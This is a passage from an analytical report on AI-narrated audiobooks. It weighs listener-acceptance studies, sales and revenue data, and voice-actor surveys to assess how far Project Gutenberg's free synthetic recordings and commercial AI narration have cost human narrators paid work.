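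Each title in Argon's longstoryshort series costs €0.99 and uses a licensed ElevenLabs voice, according to *argon startet KI-Experiment longstoryshort um Klassiker der Backlist zu bewerben* (2026), on the trade site BuchMarkt. Argon's editors check and revise the texts, and the company labels the recordings as AI productions on the cover, in the product description and in a spoken announcement at the start. Argon's publisher, Heike Schmidtke, told the site that AI cannot match the depth and nuance of human interpretation and, as she understands the technology, never will. The managing director, Frederik Wehmeier, called the series an experiment and hoped it would interest listeners in Argon's full-length human readings, according to Schlinger (2026) in *argon wagt Experiment mit Hörbüchern im KI-Remix*. Amazon had defended the Kindle's voice in much the same way seventeen years earlier.

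Wehmeier's defence is plausible, and Argon can test it by tracking sales of the unabridged recordings that the short versions point listeners to. But cost does not explain why a machine had to read the short versions. At the US union minimum of $250 per finished hour, a narrator would receive $125 for a half-hour recording. German fees may differ and a studio costs extra, but a few hundred sales at €0.99 could plausibly cover the narrator's fee. A half-hour reading is also the sort of small job that a newcomer could do. Argon's series therefore supports the worry about beginners better than the worry about falling prices. At €0.99 for thirty minutes, listeners pay nearly €2 per hour of audio, which is more per hour than Audible charges for its synthetic *Odyssey*, at $3.99 for the whole poem.

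However, the price may not hold. Six days after the launch, Tischer (2026) showed readers in *Klassiker in 30 Minuten* how to make similar audiobooks with a prompt, ElevenLabs and a homemade cover. Anyone may do this with works by the same three authors.

Entangled Text's *Audible adds AI-voiced audiobook overviews as Recaps and Ask a Question widen* (2026) reported on 17 November that Argon "faces boycott" over the series. The boycott is best treated as an allegation for now, because no second report has confirmed it and it is unclear who called for it or whether any narrator has refused work. A dispute over film dubbing in Germany is better documented. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Schafft KI Synchronsprecher ab?* reports that the German voices of the series *Stranger Things* are boycotting Netflix and that dubbing actors fear losing their jobs to AI. This shows that German voice performers will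 act together over AI, but it is not evidence about Argon.

### How much a free collection can be blamed for

The main reply to all this is that Project Gutenberg did not cause the commercial turn. Google and Apple were already in the market, and Audible's first AI-voiced titles appeared only a few months after the free collection, too soon to have been a response to it. The companies also had their own reasons. Bookwire says that the gap between the number of e-books and audiobooks keeps widening, partly because self-publishing and AI-assisted writing produce so many new e-books. In some places, software creates a market that did not exist before, and few narrators there had paid work to lose. Ama Dadson, whose company AkooBooks makes audiobooks for African listeners, told a Madrid conference in February 2026 that AI narration made this market possible, though she conceded that it handles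 emotion and non-English languages poorly.

A defender of the narrators could answer that the collection made synthetic reading respectable, because a well-liked charity gave it away, blind readers stood to benefit and TIME praised it. That may have had some influence, but publishers would probably have made the same decisions about their own lists without the collection.

This reply weakens the spread argument most. AI narration has reached publishers' lists and new books, as narrators feared, but not through the Gutenberg collection, so the argument fails as a claim about what the charity started.

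The complaint that AI narration pushes down fees still holds for AI narration in general, but Project Gutenberg deserves little of the blame. LibriVox had been giving away recordings of the same kind of book since 2005, and the pressure on fees comes mostly from software that publishers can use on any title. The complaint that beginners lose work also holds for AI narration in general, and the order in which the companies adopted the technology makes that complaint more credible. Project Gutenberg's free collection adds to that loss only in the marginal case where a new narrator records an old book at her own expense and finds that a synthetic version is already available.

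The reply doesn't weaken the argument from direct substitution, which never depended on what Apple or Audible did. A free recording of *Frankenstein* competes with a paid one regardless of who made it or why. But substitution can cost narrators money only on titles that somebody would have paid to record or hear, which number a few hundred at most. The effect grows with the quality of the voice.

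## Whether listeners accept a synthetic narrator in place of a human one

A free synthetic recording of *Frankenstein* takes a sale from a paid recording only if the would-be buyer accepts the synthetic voice. Researchers have tested this mostly by playing people short excerpts and asking for ratings. In the newest experiments, synthetic and human voices usually get similar ratings. Results differ on how much it matters whether listeners know which kind of voice they are hearing, and there is little evidence about whole books.

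### A minute at a time

*Who cares about artificial intelligence?*, the University of Vienna study that called AI voices a viable substitute, was an online experiment with 500 people who described themselves as audiobook listeners. Ahrens-Schwabe and Kosch (2025) described the design in *AI Voices and The Audiobook* five months before the results appeared. The team took passages from professionally produced German audiobooks and made an AI version of each with ElevenLabs' software. Each participant heard four one-minute excerpts and rated the narrator's voice after each.

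The team independently varied whether the voice was human or synthetic and whether participants were told beforehand that it was AI or told nothing about it. This produced four groups, of about 125 people each if they were equal in size. One group listened to professional actors after being told the voice was AI.

The team described the differences in ratings between human and synthetic voices as "minute". Telling people that the voice was AI did not change how the two compared. Direct speech, which requires the narrator to switch between characters, made no difference either, nor did the listener's age or gender. People's comfort with technology predicted their ratings best, but only weakly.

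An experiment of this size can miss small differences. Psychologists often express a gap between two groups as

*d* = (average rating of human voices − average rating of AI voices) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread. With 250 people per voice, and the usual settings of a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of detection, the smallest gap the Vienna team could reliably find is about

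(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/250) ≈ 0.25

With a difference of that size, the average listener in one group gives a higher mark than about 60 per cent of the other group, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. The test may therefore have missed a slight advantage for the professionals, but a large one is unlikely, at least over one minute.

The experiment's design does not fully support the word "substitute," because no participant heard both versions of a passage or chose between them. Separate groups can give two recordings similar ratings even when a person who heard both would clearly prefer one.

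By contrast, an older study, *Synthetic versus human voices in audiobooks* (Rodero and Lucas, 2023, first published online in 2021), found that people paid more attention to human voices, responded to them more emotionally and remembered more of what they heard. Rodero and Lucas called this the "human emotional intimacy effect". The software has improved a great deal since then, so their result may reflect the voices of that time more than any lasting preference. Project Gutenberg's voice dates from 2023, between the two studies, and neither team tested it.

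### The AI cast that beat a narrator

In July 2026, *Can AI audiobooks narrate better than humans?* (Priyadarshini, 2026), an article on the technology site Digital Trends, reported that people had rated AI-narrated audiobooks as more engaging and of higher quality than human-narrated ones. The US survey firm Edison Research conducted the study and announced it in *In Largest Study of Its Kind, U.S. Fiction Audiobook Consumers Rate Spoken*. Spoken, a company that sells AI audiobook production, paid for the study.

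Edison Research's *Surprise* describes a May 2026 survey of 1,005 American fiction listeners, who were randomly assigned to two groups. Both groups heard excerpts from the same new science-fiction thriller, one read by a single professional narrator and the other produced by Spoken's software, which gives each character a separate voice. The software's output was unedited. Listeners did not know how their recording was made until after they had rated it. Edison weighted the groups to match in age, gender, ethnicity and interest in science fiction.

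| Share of each group | AI cast | Single human narrator | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable overall | 61% | 53% | +8 |
| Rated the narration's quality highly | 66% | 60% | +6 |
| Engaged | 58% | 49% | +9 |
| Believed the voice was human | 61% | 65% | −4 |
| Would buy, after learning how it was made | 46% | 49% | −3 |

With about 500 people in each group, the 95 per cent margin of error on each gap is

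1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/500 + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/500) ≈ 6 points

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two percentages written as fractions. The leads in engagement and favourability are therefore probably real and the lead in quality is borderline. Chance could explain the last two rows.

The main problem is that the recordings differed in two ways, because the synthetic one had a cast and the human one had a single narrator. The study had no group that heard a full cast of human actors, which would have shown which difference mattered. Listeners do seem to like casts, and 81 per cent of frequent listeners in the survey were interested in a distinct voice for each character. For passages of exposition, without several characters, Edison Research found that listeners rated the human narrator higher. This is the closest the study comes to comparing a single synthetic voice with a single human one.

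The exposition result is the relevant one for the Gutenberg collection, which uses a single neutral voice for everything. But Edison tested only one book and one narrator, and a different narrator might have done better or worse. Storytel says that 89 per cent of its listeners have at some point abandoned a book because the voice did not suit them. A synthetic voice could win over such a listener by suiting them better than the professional who recorded the book, even if it is no better than the average professional.

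### Can people tell?

The 89 per cent figure comes from Storytel's (2024) announcement of Voice Switcher, a feature launched in Sweden that let subscribers replace the original narrator with a synthetic voice on 25 titles. The company also reported that nine in ten people "could not tell which narration was human". Its product chief, Johan Ståhle, said the test was done "amongst people on the streets of Stockholm". Storytel ran the test itself on a product it was about to sell, and the announcement does not give the number of people or the procedure. Weber repeats the figure as nine out of ten "listeners", which makes the passers-by sound like Storytel's customers.

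The nine-in-ten failure rate is also odd because guessing would produce a lower one. If people heard one human and one machine and guessed, about half would pick correctly. With one human and three machines, which is what the feature offers, about a quarter would. For nine in ten to fail, either many people must have mistaken a machine for the person, or Storytel counted "don't know" as a failure.

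In May and June 2026, the research firm Crowd React Media tested 1,326 weekly radio listeners aged 18 to 45, according to Radio Online's *Study*. The scripts were a station promotion and a Mother's Day reminder. Each participant heard only a human or only an AI version, without knowing which, and listeners rated the two nearly the same for professionalism and authenticity. Coats (2026), in *Study*, reported for the trade magazine Radio Ink that 59 per cent of those who heard the human identified the voice correctly, while 55 per cent of those who heard the AI thought it was a person.

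These percentages sound more impressive when quoted singly than they do together. If 55 per cent took the machine for a person, then at most 45 per cent recognised it, and the average rate of correct answers across the two groups is at most

(59 + 45) / 2 = 52 per cent

The same calculation for the Spoken study, where 65 per cent were right about the human and at most 39 per cent about the machine, also gives 52 per cent, against 50 for random guessing. In both studies most people assumed that any voice was human, and their answers barely depended on which one they had heard.

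In an experiment at the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 75 people judged recordings of a sentence spoken in several emotional tones. They often mistook the synthetic voices for human ones but still found them less attractive on average, according to the Max Planck Society's *How attractive do AI voices sound?*. Cheerful voices, human or synthetic, were rated more attractive than sad or angry ones. Novels contain both cheerful and sad passages, so the same software would get different scores depending on which kind a researcher tested.

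### What the label does

In *The label effect in speech perception*, Kipp, Hanenberg and colleagues tested how the sound of a voice and listeners' beliefs about its source each affect their ratings. They played 200 participants short excerpts from novels, read either by humans or by voice clones made with ElevenLabs' Multilingual v2 model. They labelled each recording "human" or "AI-generated", sometimes falsely. Human voices scored higher than clones, and recordings labelled "human" scored higher than those labelled "AI-generated", whatever their true source.

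The most useful finding is the comparison between the two false labels. Suppose that the effects simply add up:

rating = *a* + *v* (if the voice is human) + *l* (if the label says "human")

In this experiment, listeners rated an AI voice labelled "human" higher than a human voice labelled "AI-generated", so the label affected their ratings more than whether the voice was human.

Kipp and the Vienna team disagree on both points, since the Vienna team found almost no difference between the voices and no effect from telling listeners that a voice was AI. The designs may explain part of this. Kipp and colleagues compared the label "AI" with an explicit assurance that the speaker was a person. The Vienna team compared it with no information, and participants who were told nothing may have wondered about the voice anyway. The Vienna team also recruited audiobook listeners, who may attend more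 to the story than to the label, and used the best ElevenLabs voices available, which were probably newer than Kipp's. Nobody has yet run the two designs on the same voices, so this explanation remains a guess.

Other evidence supports Kipp. The radio listeners had rated the voices almost equally, but their views shifted considerably after they learned which was synthetic. TechRadar's *People don't trust bad AI voices* reported that the Estonian startup Vocal Image played voices from 20 text-to-speech models to more than 10,000 people over a month without saying that any were synthetic. It found a strong negative link between detecting an AI voice and liking it, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a bad voice is both easier to spot and less pleasant. Listeners also trusted a Chinese startup's voices more than those of Google, Amazon or Microsoft, whose voices Project Gutenberg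 used.

The label also accounts for much of the gap between what people say they would try and what they rate well in blind tests. Stated attitudes are mostly hostile. Talkers' *Edison* (2026) reports that when Edison asked weekly podcast consumers how they would feel if their favourite host began using an AI-generated version to present the show, 66 per cent reacted negatively and a third said they would feel "deceived". That question concerns a host listeners already follow, so the answers probably overstate how much they would mind an anonymous voice reading Jack London, though they may be about right for a narrator with a following.

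In the Spoken study, only 31 per cent said at the outset that they would be likely to listen to an AI audiobook. After hearing an excerpt, 65 per cent said they would be likely to listen to one made with Spoken's system. The second question was easier to say yes to because it named a product that people had just heard and mostly liked. For the first, they had to imagine an AI narrator, and many probably thought of the voice on a telephone menu. Some of those who didn't say yes at the outset may also object on principle, for example because they want narrators to keep their jobs. A blind test cannot measure that objection, because listeners don't know they are hearing a synthetic voice.

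Listeners' stated attitudes to AI narration are the better guide to whether they will start a book wherever the seller labels its AI recordings, as Argon and Storytel do. Blind ratings better indicate whether they will keep listening once they have started. A free, well-labelled recording could therefore satisfy most of the people who try it and still put many others off trying it.

### From a clip to ten hours

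Four one-minute excerpts make up less than 1 per cent of a ten-hour book, and some faults are too rare to show up in them. If a system mispronounces a name or misreads a sentence once every ten minutes on average, the whole book would contain about sixty such mistakes, but the chance of hearing any in the four minutes of excerpts is only about one in three.

ElevenLabs, describing its work for Storytel, mentions pronunciation dictionaries, proper nouns generated in advance and checks on characters' names. It acknowledges that offering the feature across the full catalogue depends on reducing the manual editing it now needs. Nobody edited the Gutenberg recordings in that way. Familiarity may still help listeners accept them. *Audiobook enjoyment is enhanced by narrator pleasantness and familiarity*, a preprint, links enjoyment to knowing the narrator's voice, and someone who listens to several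 Gutenberg titles hears the same voice each time.

The clip experiments also depend on attentive listening, but many people give audiobooks only part of their attention. In Storytel's *The 2026 Story Report* (2026), 55 to 68 per cent of listeners, depending on the country, said they had started with audiobooks so they could do other things at the same time, and 34 to 54 per cent listen during household chores. Karl Berglund, a literary scholar at Uppsala, studied Storytel's records for almost half a million Swedish users and found many sessions that begin late at night and stop after exactly thirty minutes or three hours. He explains in Uppsala University's *New book highlights impact of streamed reading* (2024) that these listeners had fallen asleep.

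Listeners probably accept a synthetic narrator more readily at bedtime, when a plain, even voice will do. It is less clear that they do so while washing up, because slightly wrong timing makes a sentence harder to follow and they have less attention to spare.

Ratings are a poor guide to whether people will keep listening or pay. The preprint on enjoyment comes closer to measuring whether they keep listening. After each excerpt, participants chose between waiting to hear more of the story and skipping to the next one, and those who enjoyed an excerpt more were more willing to wait. The experiment used only synthetic speech, so it cannot show whether people wait longer for a human narrator. Adding one would be easy, and publishers would learn more from the result than from another set of ratings.

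The best available figure on payment is intention to buy in the Spoken study, which was 46 per cent against 49. The company calls these "statistically comparable", a description at which the trade writer Brad Hill said he might "raise an eyebrow" (Hill, in *Fiction audiobook consumers prefer AI to human narration … sometimes, in certain ways*). The description is accurate, because a three-point gap is well inside the margin of error. But the same margin allows a true gap of nine points, and the difference between three points and nine matters for narrators' fees.

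Take the invented seven-hour book again, with software at $20 per finished hour and $5 earned per copy, and suppose that the human reading would sell 4,000 copies. If the three-point gap carried over to sales, the synthetic version would sell about 245 fewer. The human reading would then be worth $1,225 more, and the publisher could afford to pay a narrator up to

$20 + $1,225 / 7 = $195 per finished hour

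which is below the union minimum of $250. With a nine-point gap, the synthetic version would lose about 735 sales, the limit would rise to $545, and the narrator would be an easy choice. The survey is consistent with both. It is also a survey of intentions, and people who say they would buy a book often don't.

People will put up with a lot in a recording they don't have to pay for. A pirated AI reading of John Grisham's *The Widow* on YouTube has had more than 80,000 views, according to Weber, although listeners called the voice "boring" and "awful". The view count includes people who stopped early, so it doesn't show how many listened to the end.

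Listeners seem to prefer a human reading when it costs them nothing extra, as Storytel's Helena Gustafsson told a London Book Fair panel in March 2025. Publishers Weekly's *The Audiobook Business Learns to Embrace AI* reported her saying that the audience for AI voices was "still very small", even though Storytel offers them beside the original narrations. She had commercial reasons to say the opposite. Similarly, the Royal National Institute of Blind People's *Synthetic Speech for Audio Description* (2024) notes that blind people have largely kept synthetic speech for work, study and material with no human alternative.

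Berglund is now working with Sarah Hedman-Dybeck on a study that could replace Gustafsson's impression with data. *Machines telling stories* (Berglund and Hedman-Dybeck, 2025) describes combining logs of Voice Switcher sessions with surveys of the same listeners, which should show whether people who choose a synthetic voice stay with it and whether those who say they dislike AI narration avoid it in practice. The results were still tentative in November 2025. The logs cannot show whether listeners would pay more or less for one voice than the other, because Storytel offers both versions of a title to the same subscribers.

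## Whether narrators have lost paid work

US publishers earned more from audiobooks in 2025 than in 2024, and almost none of the money came from AI narration. In a US survey, about one in five voice actors said they had lost work to synthetic voices. Both findings can be true because sales figures measure what audiobooks earn, while the voice actors were reporting on jobs of every kind, including advertisements and training videos. Neither figure measures how much paid work narrators have lost to AI.

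### What AI-narrated books earn

The Audio Publishers Association (APA), a US trade body, commissions two surveys a year. The research firm Toluna collects revenue and title counts from publishers, and Edison Research, which also ran the Spoken study, questions listeners. The latest results came out in June, and Price (2026), in *Audio Publishers Association Reports Audiobook Sales Jump 9% to $2.43 Billion*, reprinted the release. Revenue grew by 9 per cent in 2025 to $2.43 billion. Publishers reported over 750,000 active titles, 43 per cent more than the year before. AI-narrated titles brought in 0.03 per cent of the revenue, or

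$2.43 billion × 0.0003 ≈ $730,000

At the union minimum of $250 per finished hour, that would pay narrators for about 415 seven-hour books.

Dan Holloway, news editor of the Alliance of Independent Authors, found the percentage "hard to believe" because he thinks AI tools explain much of the growth in titles (Holloway (2026), in *News Summary*). The decimal point may be misplaced, and 3 per cent would be $73 million, but Audible's listening figures make that seem unlikely. The company recently announced more than 50 million minutes of AI audio listening (Friedman (2026)), or about 833,000 hours. Revenue of $730,000 would be 88 cents for each of those hours, and $73 million would be about $87.

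The 0.03 per cent figure is probably right, judging by what Amazon charges for audiobooks with synthetic narration. Amazon's *Terms and Conditions for the Beta Version of Audiobooks with Virtual Voice*, which cover its tool for self-publishing authors who want a synthetic reading of their e-book, set a price between $3.99 and $14.99. For a seven-hour book, that is 57 cents to $2.14 per hour. The 3 per cent figure would require an hourly price about forty times the top of that range. The comparison is rough, because Friedman does not give the period that Audible's figure covers and other companies also sell AI narration.

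Holloway's claim about income per title is better supported. PPC Land (2026) gives the 2024 count as over 525,000 titles, so average revenue per title fell by almost a quarter, from about $4,230 to $3,240. A narrator on royalty share earns less if her own books follow the average, but they may not, because many new titles that hardly sell would lower the average without affecting anyone else's sales.

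But AI narration probably does not account for the whole increase. If all 225,000 additional titles had synthetic voices, they would have earned about $3.24 each that year, less than the lowest price of a single Virtual Voice audiobook.

### What listeners told the same association

For the APA's consumer survey, Edison Research questioned 1,706 American adults online in February 2026. All of them listened to spoken-word audio, and 1,020 had listened to an audiobook. Only 16 per cent of those 1,020 had heard one with an AI voice. The share willing to try one was 61 per cent, down from 70 per cent in the 2025 survey and, according to Publishers Weekly (2025), 77 per cent in 2023.

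If each survey included about 1,000 audiobook listeners, chance alone would rarely move the result by more than four points from one survey to the next, so the fall is probably real. The results don't show why it happened. Some people may have tried an AI narrator and disliked it, and others may have turned against the idea without hearing one.

A larger survey appears to contradict this one. The research firm NielsenIQ surveyed 18,000 consumers in 11 countries for Audible, and about half said they would try AI narration. Dupuy (2026), in *Frankfurter Buchmesse 2026*, takes this as a sign that resistance is weakening faster than publishers had assumed, but he reports no earlier result from the same survey that would show a trend, and half is lower than the APA's 61 per cent. He also cautions that Audible has not explained its methods and that being open to AI is not the same as buying. In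 most of the countries, people were more interested in AI narration for fiction than for non-fiction, though the researchers who made the Gutenberg voice thought it better suited to non-fiction.

### Many titles and very little money

The most striking figure on the other side is Weber's claim that AI-narrated audiobooks "now account for 23% of new releases". She credits it to an unnamed 2025 survey. In the same sentence she says that 35 per cent of audiobook consumers had listened to an audiobook on YouTube, which matches the APA's 2025 results. But Publishers Weekly's account of those results does not include the 23 per cent, and a survey of listeners could not have produced it, because listeners don't know what publishers release and the figure would require a count of titles.

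AI-narrated books could still make up a large share of new titles while earning a tiny share of revenue. If 23 per cent of the 225,000 titles added in 2025 had AI narration, that would be about 52,000 titles, and $730,000 in revenue would average $14 each. The remaining 698,000 titles would have averaged about $3,480, roughly 250 times as much.

A gap that wide is plausible because the software mostly adds audiobooks with low expected sales and low prices. When Amazon launched Virtual Voice in 2023, only 4 per cent of the titles self-published through its Kindle Direct Publishing service had an audiobook, according to Publishers Weekly. The usual obstacle was cost. Rijo cites an ACX estimate of about $200 per finished hour for narration and another $200 for editing and mastering, with about 9,300 words to the hour, so a 65,000-word novel would cost about $2,800. An author who expects to sell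 thirty copies won't spend that, but may well use a free tool. Audiobooks released late in the year also have only a few weeks to earn anything.

Narrators can lose more in fees than synthetic audiobooks earn. Authors sometimes pay a narrator more than the audiobook earns because they hope it will sell or want it to exist. If an author would have paid a narrator $1,750 for such a book but uses software instead, the narrator loses the whole fee, even if the synthetic version earns $14.

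### How many books Virtual Voice has read

Virtual Voice is the easiest source of AI narration to count, because Audible labels its titles. Bloomberg's count was over 40,000 in May 2024, about six months after the launch (Cader, 2024, *KDP Virtual Voice Beta Has Produced Over 40,000 Audible Titles*). A year later, *Audible is expanding its AI-narrated audiobook library* reported that a search of Audible returned over 50,000. That count, the latest available, is now about eighteen months old.

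Virtual Voice's growth seems to have slowed sharply, from about 40,000 titles in the first six months to about 10,000 in the next twelve. Both counts are round minimums, so the true slowdown could be smaller. Authors probably converted their existing e-books first and then added new ones as they wrote them. Audible had more than a million titles at the time, according to a promotional article in Publishers Weekly (2025), so about one in twenty used Virtual Voice. If AI really narrates 23 per cent of new releases, either Virtual Voice's growth must have sped up again or most of those releases must come from other companies' tools.

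According to Amazon's *Audiobooks with virtual voice eligibility and troubleshooting*, an e-book does not qualify for Virtual Voice if it already has an Audible audiobook. An author therefore cannot put a synthetic version beside a narrator's existing recording on Audible, so narrators can lose only jobs that authors have not yet offered them.

The formula for lost fees that gave the estimates for the Gutenberg collection also gives a rough size for that loss. If authors would have hired narrators for 4 per cent of the 50,000 books, the same share as for self-published Kindle books in general, and the software prevented every one of those commissions, the loss is

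50,000 × 7 hours × $250 × 0.04 = $3.5 million

spread over the tool's first eighteen months. Authors who choose to make an audiobook are probably keener on audio than the average author, so the share could be higher. At 10 per cent the loss is $8.75 million. Either sum is several times the $730,000 that all AI-narrated titles earned in the APA's 2025 figures. The rate may be too high, since many self-publishing authors offer narrators royalty share instead of a fee.

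Some AI narration could also lead to work for human narrators. Google pitched its tool to publishers as a way to test demand for a title before paying a narrator, according to Rijo. A count of titles that moved from a synthetic voice to a human one would show how often publishers go on to hire a narrator.

### What the revenue figure misses

PPC Land reports that 157 million American adults have listened to an audiobook. If 16 per cent of them have heard an AI voice, that is about 25 million people, and $730,000 comes to three cents each. Some of them listened before 2025, and others may have counted a phone reading an e-book aloud as an AI voice. Even so, most people who have heard AI narration cannot have paid the publishers in the survey for it.

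Free releases explain part of this. The Project Gutenberg collection adds nothing to audiobook revenue however many people listen to it. If it drew listeners away from paid human readings, the APA's total would fall slightly and the AI share would barely change.

Subscriptions are harder to trace. In the APA survey, 48 per cent of people who had listened in the past year used a subscription service. Amazon's terms for Virtual Voice show how little money some of that listening produces. When an Audible member takes a title as part of a membership, Amazon credits the title with

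receipts = list price × (what members paid ÷ the full price of everything they took)

and pays the author 40 per cent of the result. For example, if members' payments come to half of the full price, a $5.99 audiobook brings in $3.00 and the author gets $1.20. Some plans let subscribers listen without buying individual titles, and there the author gets a share of a monthly fund, based on the amount of listening. The APA's release does not explain how its publishers report such payments.

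YouTube is probably a larger gap. PPC Land reports that 45 per cent of people who listened to audiobooks in the past year had heard a free one there, up from 38 per cent in the 2025 survey. Publishers Weekly says that most audiobooks on the site are pirated. Nobody has published the share with AI voices, but pirates have a reason to use them. YouTube looks for pirated uploads by comparing the audio with known recordings, and according to Weber, publishers told the New York Times that changing the voice can be enough to prevent a match. A synthetic reading has no audio in common with the narrator's recording, but it can still cost her money if she is on royalty share and listeners choose the free copy.

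The survey also leaves out most of the companies and people who publish audiobooks. The Audio Publishers Association's *Audiobook Revenue Increases by Double Digits for the 11th Year* (2023) describes it as a survey of members, 28 of whom supplied data, including Audible and the large publishing houses. Publishers Weekly (2024) put the number at 27 for the following year. The survey omits self-published authors' sales through Google or Spotify unless a member reports them. Even Audible must have reported only some of its titles, since its library holds more than the 750,000 that all the publishers together reported. The $730,000 is therefore a minimum.

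### What voice actors report

The National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), a US non-profit, asks voice actors each year about lost work. Its 2026 report, *The State of Voiceover*, had 1,379 responses, collected between 22 January and 22 February. The 2025 edition had 1,305, collected the previous February.

| Survey | Run by | Responses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2025 | NAVA | 1,305 | 14 or 15 per cent had knowingly lost work to synthetic voices |
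| US, 2026 | NAVA | 1,379 | 21 per cent had knowingly lost work to synthetic voices |
| UK, 2025 | Voiceovers, an agency | Not given | 65 per cent had lower income, nearly 25 per cent had higher income |

The share of voice actors who had lost work to AI in NAVA's 2025 figures is uncertain because its publicity is inconsistent. NAVA's press release *Nearly 15 percent of Voice Actors Say They Have Lost Jobs* (2026) gives 21 per cent in its text, "a six percent increase" on 2025, but its headline seems to repeat the older result. BriefGlance's *Voices of Concern* (2026) gives 14 per cent for 2025 and specifies that the work was lost "in the past year", while the press release mentions no period. If NAVA asked about the past year, one in five lost work in a single year. If it asked about a whole career, the rise of six or seven points is roughly the share who lost work to AI for the first time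 that year.

Chance would rarely produce a rise of more than three points in samples of this size. Bias is the greater risk. NAVA recruited people through social media posts, voice-acting groups on Facebook and its own contact list of around 4,000 names. Someone who has lost a client to AI has more reason to answer, so 21 per cent may be too high for the profession.

But the survey counts only work that people knowingly lost, which leads it to undercount losses. According to NAVA, people found out when the client told them that a synthetic voice would replace them, when the work stopped with little or no notice, or when they heard a synthetic version of their own voice. Narrators rarely have any of these signs. If an author uses Virtual Voice instead of advertising for a narrator, nobody learns that they would have got the job. Because the survey has errors in both directions, it is better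 evidence that losses rose than of their exact level.

The British survey covers changes in income from any cause. For its *State of the Industry Report 2025*, the agency Voiceovers surveyed its subscribers, and about 36 per cent reported a significant fall in earnings and 29 per cent a slight one. The year before, close to three quarters had reported a fall and only 13 per cent a rise, so conditions seem to have improved. However, 7 per cent of the previous year's respondents planned to leave or wind down their voice work, and some of the improvement may come from those who left no longer answering the survey.

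Several of the agency's subscribers commented that the industry's problems were "not solely AI related", and some wondered whether there were too many voice artists. Thirty per cent of subscribers now earn more than 95 per cent of their income from voice work, down from around 40 per cent two years earlier. Meanwhile, UK audiobook sales rose by about 10 per cent to £255 million, according to Holloway. Voice actors' earnings can therefore fall while audiobook sales rise, partly because most voice work is not audiobooks.

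Australian figures may come from *Voice Actors & AI* (2026), an anonymous questionnaire from the Australian Association of Voice Actors about how AI voices have affected members' careers. The association plans to use the answers to brief the government.

Accounts from audiobook narrators are few and contradictory. Tanya Eby, who had narrated full-time for twenty years, said in 2023 that her workload had halved in six months (The Guardian Nigeria's *Audio book narrators say AI is already taking away business*). Her bookings then ran only to June, instead of the usual August. The drop came before the Gutenberg release in July, so the collection cannot have caused it. US audiobook revenue grew by 9 per cent that year, but total revenue can be a poor guide to one narrator's bookings.

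One performer in a Reddit discussion collected in Hill's *Pennies on the dollar* reported losing up to 75 per cent of their income over three years. The lost work included regular jobs such as training videos, which are closer than novels to the work businesses now give to software. Another said that the easy jobs on which newcomers used to learn were nearly all gone. But a full-time union narrator with over a decade's experience said that listeners had "mostly said no" to AI. These accounts fit the fear that beginners lose work first, though a few self-selected posts cannot establish it.

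### What producers say they use AI for

Producers' own reports suggest that much of the AI in audiobook production is not used for narration. The consultancy Dosdoce.com questioned 85 people from studios, publishers, streaming platforms and distributors for its white paper *Who is Narrating the Future?* (Cox, 2026), which the Frankfurt Book Fair published in September 2026. Of these, 85 per cent used AI somewhere in production, but only 17 per cent, about 14 people, used it in more than six stages. Respondents said that they used AI with people and not to replace them, but because they are the employers, narrators would want to check this claim against actual commissions.

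The respondents reported savings of 20 to 50 per cent by the second and third years, while vendors promise 85 to 95 per cent. Cox says the white paper attributes the difference to companies using AI in only one or two stages. Some of those savings could help narrators. By the ACX estimate, editing and mastering make up half the cost of a finished hour, so software that halved that expense would cut the cost of a human reading from $400 to $300 per finished hour without reducing the narrator's fee. Editors and proof-listeners would lose work in that case. Several of Hill's Reddit narrators praised AI tools for audio repair and proofreading.

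None of these surveys counts the jobs on offer, which would measure demand better than recollections do. ACX postings would be a good source because they come from the authors most likely to switch to software. Amazon first offered Virtual Voice only to authors in the United States, so a researcher could compare the change in American postings after November 2023 with the change in postings from British authors, who could use ACX but not Virtual Voice. If American postings fell further, Virtual Voice would be the likely cause.

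### The comparison missing for old books

Public-domain books hardly show up in these figures. The APA divides revenue by genre, not by copyright status, and NAVA's headline figure combines every kind of voice work. Amazon bars public-domain books from Virtual Voice, so the count of 50,000 should include almost none. The $3.99 synthetic *Odyssey* on Audible may be there because its translation is new, or it may have come through another route. The Gutenberg recordings are free, so they have no revenue to report.

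The missing evidence is the comparison between equally famous books inside and outside the Gutenberg collection. With a count of new paid human recordings in each group before and after July 2023, the effect of the collection would be

effect = (after − before, for books in the collection) − (after − before, for books outside it)

Subtracting the second change removes whatever affected all classics alike, such as cheaper synthetic voices or a general fall in publishers' budgets.

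Suppose such a study compared two groups of 200 famous books, where each group normally gets 60 new paid recordings a year, and counted recordings for three years before and three years after the release. Each of the four totals would be about 180, and the typical chance error in the estimated effect would be about √(4 × 180), or 27 recordings. The study could reliably detect a loss of about 75 recordings over three years, which is 25 a year, or two fifths of the normal number. At seven hours per recording and $250 per finished hour, narrators' fees for those 25 recordings come to about $44,000 a year. If the study found no effect, the loss on these 200 titles would probably be smaller than that, but not necessarily zero.

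The data should be obtainable. According to Rijo, guidelines from the APA and its British counterpart have asked publishers since December 2024 to mark synthetic voices in ONIX, the book trade's standard format for catalogue data, with separate codes for a purely synthetic voice and one based on a real actor. For older recordings, someone would have to check each narrator's name by hand and remove the LibriVox volunteers. The researcher would also have to account for film adaptations, because there are so few recordings a year that one popular adaptation in either group could hide the effect or create a false one. Christopher Nolan's *Odyssey*, for example, probably prompted new readings of Homer.

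## Whose voices the systems are built from

Some performers object to AI narration for a reason that doesn't depend on lost work. They see nothing wrong with software reading *Frankenstein* aloud, but they object when a company builds the software's voice from recordings of people who never agreed to that use and weren't paid for it. For them, the important question about the Gutenberg collection is whose recordings were used to build the voice, and on what terms.

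Companies use recorded speech to train base models and to clone voices. A base model learns how a language sounds from recordings of hundreds or thousands of people, and listeners cannot normally pick out any one of them in the result. To clone a voice, a company adds recordings of one person, from a few seconds to many hours, and the software reduces them to numbers that capture the person's pitch, timbre and accent. People who know the speaker may well recognise the output.

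The actor Stephen Fry complained that his voice had been cloned. According to Weber, someone used his Harry Potter audiobook recordings in 2023 to make the illegal clone. That September, Fry played a London audience a documentary narration that he had never recorded.

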